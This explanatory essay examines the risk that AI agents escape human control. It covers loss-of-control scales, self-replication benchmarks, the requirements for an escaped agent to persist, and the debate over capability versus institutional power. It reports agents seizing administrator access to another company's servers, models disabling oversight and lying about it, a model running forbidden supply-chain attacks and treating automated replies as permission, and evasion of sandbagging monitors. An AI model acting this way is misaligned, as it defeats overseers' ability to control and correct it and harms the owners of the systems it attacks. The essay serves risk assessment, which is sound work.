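The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity.

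Others use the term more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events, technically counts even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that sorts cases by the severity of their effects and how hard those effects are to interrupt. A minor, brief event is a deviation, a severe but brief one is a bounded loss of control, and a severe and lasting one is a strict loss of control. The July attack was somewhere between a deviation and a bounded loss of control, whereas the argument ends with a strict loss of control.

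The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, proposes a finer scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*. The scale depends on seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources.

| Level | What people observe |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
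| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is hard to contain |

The July attack is hard to assign to a single level. It began in a test, which suggests level 1, but it reached another company's live servers. It also combined several indicators and did measurable harm, which are signs of level 4, although such attacks were not widespread.

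Level 5 depends on whether people can correct the trouble, whereas levels 1 to 4 mostly track where it occurs and how often. A run of level 3 incidents could lead to better safeguards without escalating. IST thinks all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or products, but still calls loss of control hypothetical.

### What would make it last

An agent that breaks into a server usually still runs on its operator's machines. For the loss of control to last, the agent would need at least four more things.

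An escaped agent would have to run without its developer's support, so it would need a working copy of its model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, on someone else's computers. The weights normally stay on the developer's computers, and the agent stops when the developer stops running the model. Open-weight models already meet this condition, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Developers can't recall weights they have published, though the owner of each machine can still switch off the copy running on it.

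The agent would also have to obtain resources. The strongest models need expensive chips, and whoever pays for them may question how they are being used. The agent would then have to survive attempts to correct it, since people who find one copy will look for others and close whatever security gap it used.

Finally, an agent would need a persistent tendency to do all this. The July agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. An agent would need a much more durable goal, or a task that never ends, to keep evading people for months.

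### From under 5% to over 60%

Self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and runs there, would give an escaped agent much of what it needs. The UK's AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the component skills: obtaining a model's weights and obtaining computing power, then getting a copy to run and keeping it running. AISI tests the agents in closed environments and simulates outside services when it can.

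AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) but struggled to start copies and keep them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

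These tests are better at ruling out self-replication than at showing that it is possible. A model that can't do the individual steps probably can't replicate itself, so a score under 5% was quite reassuring. A score over 60% is much less reassuring, but AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

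One reason is that an agent has to use these skills successfully in sequence. If replication had four stages and an agent had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four 13% of the time. With twenty attempts, its chance of completing all four at least once would be 94%, but only if the attempts were independent and failures had no consequences. In practice, a failed attempt could alert the people the agent is trying to avoid, and an agent that lacks the skill for one stage may fail there every time.

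### Complete replication in softer settings

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test of the whole process of self-replication rather than its component skills. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that agents broke into other computers on a test network and started working copies of a model there. Some of those copies then made more. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* gives the success rate as 81%, up from 6% a year earlier.

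The test computers had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Closed models such as Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they installed an open model instead. The experiment therefore didn't test whether closed models could escape.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, believes that a rogue AI will soon be able to copy itself so widely that nobody could shut it down. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly likens the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also says the strongest models are so large that moving them would be easy to notice.

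O'Reilly's objection matters because persistence depends on how fast people remove copies as well as how fast agents make them. If each copy makes 0.9 new ones on average before somebody removes it, an outbreak that starts with 100 copies dies out after reaching a total of about 1,000, including the original 100. If each makes 1.1 on average, the outbreak keeps growing. A test in which nobody tries to remove the copies can't show whether an outbreak would die out or grow. Palisade's own simulation, which reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assumed an unlimited supply of targets, and the researchers present the result as an upper limit.

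Anthropic published further results in October. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed to self-replicate but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

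The smallest models are the easiest to spread but the least capable of outwitting people. A small model that spread by itself might resemble a computer virus that adapts to new machines, and people have lived with self-copying viruses for decades. It would be a serious and perhaps permanent nuisance, but people would not have lost control of the most powerful systems. The risk grows if small models become as capable as today's large ones, which tends to happen as algorithms improve.

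The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, said that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lacked the capacity for the sustained operation that loss of control would require. That assessment is less reassuring now, because by November recent models could finish software tasks that take a person a work week. Evading investigators requires other skills, though. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a May study by METR, which concluded that agents could start small unauthorised deployments inside four AI companies but were bad at keeping them hidden.

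### Why nobody can run the full test

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers rated how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored highly on the last question. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the evidence from the two available studies conflicted.

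Three of the six researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to slow AI development, so a wish to play down the risk is unlikely to explain their modest verdict. The six also think their selection of studies probably favours striking positive results. But they assessed models only up to mid-2025, before Palisade's 81% result and the July attack.

Laboratory settings can be more unusual than real ones, as well as easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about their actions. This is good evidence that the models can behave this way, but weak evidence of how often they would do so under ordinary instructions.

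Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking safeguards off, had carried out a complete supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software other people rely on) in 29.2% of simulated runs, although the targets were out of bounds. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of this result. The 29.2% could be too high if the model suspected a simulation and behaved worse because it expected no real victims, or too low if it behaved better because it expected an examiner.

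To look for signs of the second problem, AISI used an automated monitor to search over 2,700 transcripts for reasoning about underperforming on purpose, and found none. If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were a fair sample, the true rate of such reasoning would very likely be below about 1 in 900. But the monitor could find only what the models wrote down, and in a few transcripts models had noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

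No responsible researcher would release a capable agent onto the internet to find out whether people could regain control of it. Uuk and colleagues describe this as a limit on the evidence that research can produce about the most dangerous properties. Strong proof would therefore be missing whether or not the danger was real, so its absence is little evidence either way. Tests of component skills are more informative because they could have come out differently. For instance, RepliBench scores might have stayed near 5%.

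Whether an unauthorised action leads to lasting loss of control depends largely on how people respond, and they can rehearse that response. IST ran two tabletop exercises about a loss-of-control incident, which revealed gaps in participants' understanding of the consequences. Exercises like these can show whether anyone knows who has the authority to switch off an AI system, though not whether the system would outmanoeuvre its operators.

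### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system's capability does not by itself give it power. A system may plan brilliantly and still affect only what people have connected it to, and institutions such as companies, regulators and courts limit those connections. On this view, the argument for loss of control wrongly assumes that a system could do whatever it is capable of in principle, even in a society that has reasons to restrict it.

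Recent incidents partly support them. Hugging Face got its servers back, and AISI contained its own July incident within about an hour of discovering it. OpenAI's model was much less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with customers' instructions. People chose those limits, which mattered more than any change in the model's ability.

But the July agents also used their capability to gain a form of power when they took administrator access to Hugging Face's systems without anyone granting it. A software permission therefore restricts an agent only while the agent cannot break it. Limits that depend on people, such as a bank's rule that two employees must approve a large transfer, are harder to hack. So Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger for factories, hospitals and courts than for computer networks, where AI systems are improving fastest and where an escaped agent would have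 to run.

The institutions also performed unevenly. OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an early alert, which shows that a limit can be set without anyone enforcing it. This isn't decisive evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because institutions often improve after a failure.

Others reply that an AI system may not need to take power, because people hand over authority faster than they can check its use. AISI classified over 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services and found that new tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of just reading data. The figures cover December 2024 to July 2025 and count available tools, so they don't show how many people use them or how carefully.

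There is better evidence that checking is a weak point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and warn that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting oversight. Help Net Security describes a small example of ineffective checking in AISI's simulation. Astra often requested permission for an attack, but an automated reply left the decision to Astra. The model sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that probably no person had replied.

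None of this establishes that authority is growing faster than checking, because nobody has measured both. A company can also withdraw an agent's permissions, which makes this route to losing control more reversible than an escape, at least at first. Reversing it could become harder over time. OpenAI's research staff already say they would give up a large share of their colleagues to keep their coding agents. People's skills can also fade. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided within a few months of getting AI support. If an organisation no longer has people who can do the work, switching off the agents might be "extremely costly", which would meet the definition of lost control even if no agent resisted.

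The two positions are partly compatible. If institutions are what limits AI systems, safety depends on them continuing to do so, and competition gives them reasons to relax the limits. Bengio and colleagues add that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems.

### Whether present models are informative

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2023, rejects using present models to judge the danger of AGI. Its writer is worried about systems that, like people, can model the world, form goals and plot silently to achieve them. The writer thinks language models can't do this, which is why they seem safe and also why they won't found new fields of science. AI companies are working to remove this limit. A well-supported finding that language models are safe could therefore stop being true after a small change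 to their design, and the people who relied on it might not notice.

Several commenters thought this went too far. One pointed out that agents might automate research while doing all their serious planning in written text, where people could monitor it, and put the probability of that at about 15%. Another thought it much more likely. The post's writer conceded that the title may have been inaccurate but mostly stood by the argument.

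The July attack is evidence against the strong version of this view. Hundreds of language-model agents worked together and knowingly broke the rules, which shows much more agency than the post predicted for such models. A defender could answer that reinforcement learning on long tasks is the kind of change the post warned about. If so, the models of 2026 are already partway towards the systems that matter, and their behaviour is relevant. These agents also planned in writing that investigators could read, much as the commenters had imagined.

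A weaker version, that a clean result for one generation of models is little evidence about the next, is much easier to defend. In the simulation where Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did. Testing only GPT-5.5 would have given little reason to expect Astra's attacks. Yet AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing the newer model. Such information can't help with kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI calls how to find them an urgent and open question.
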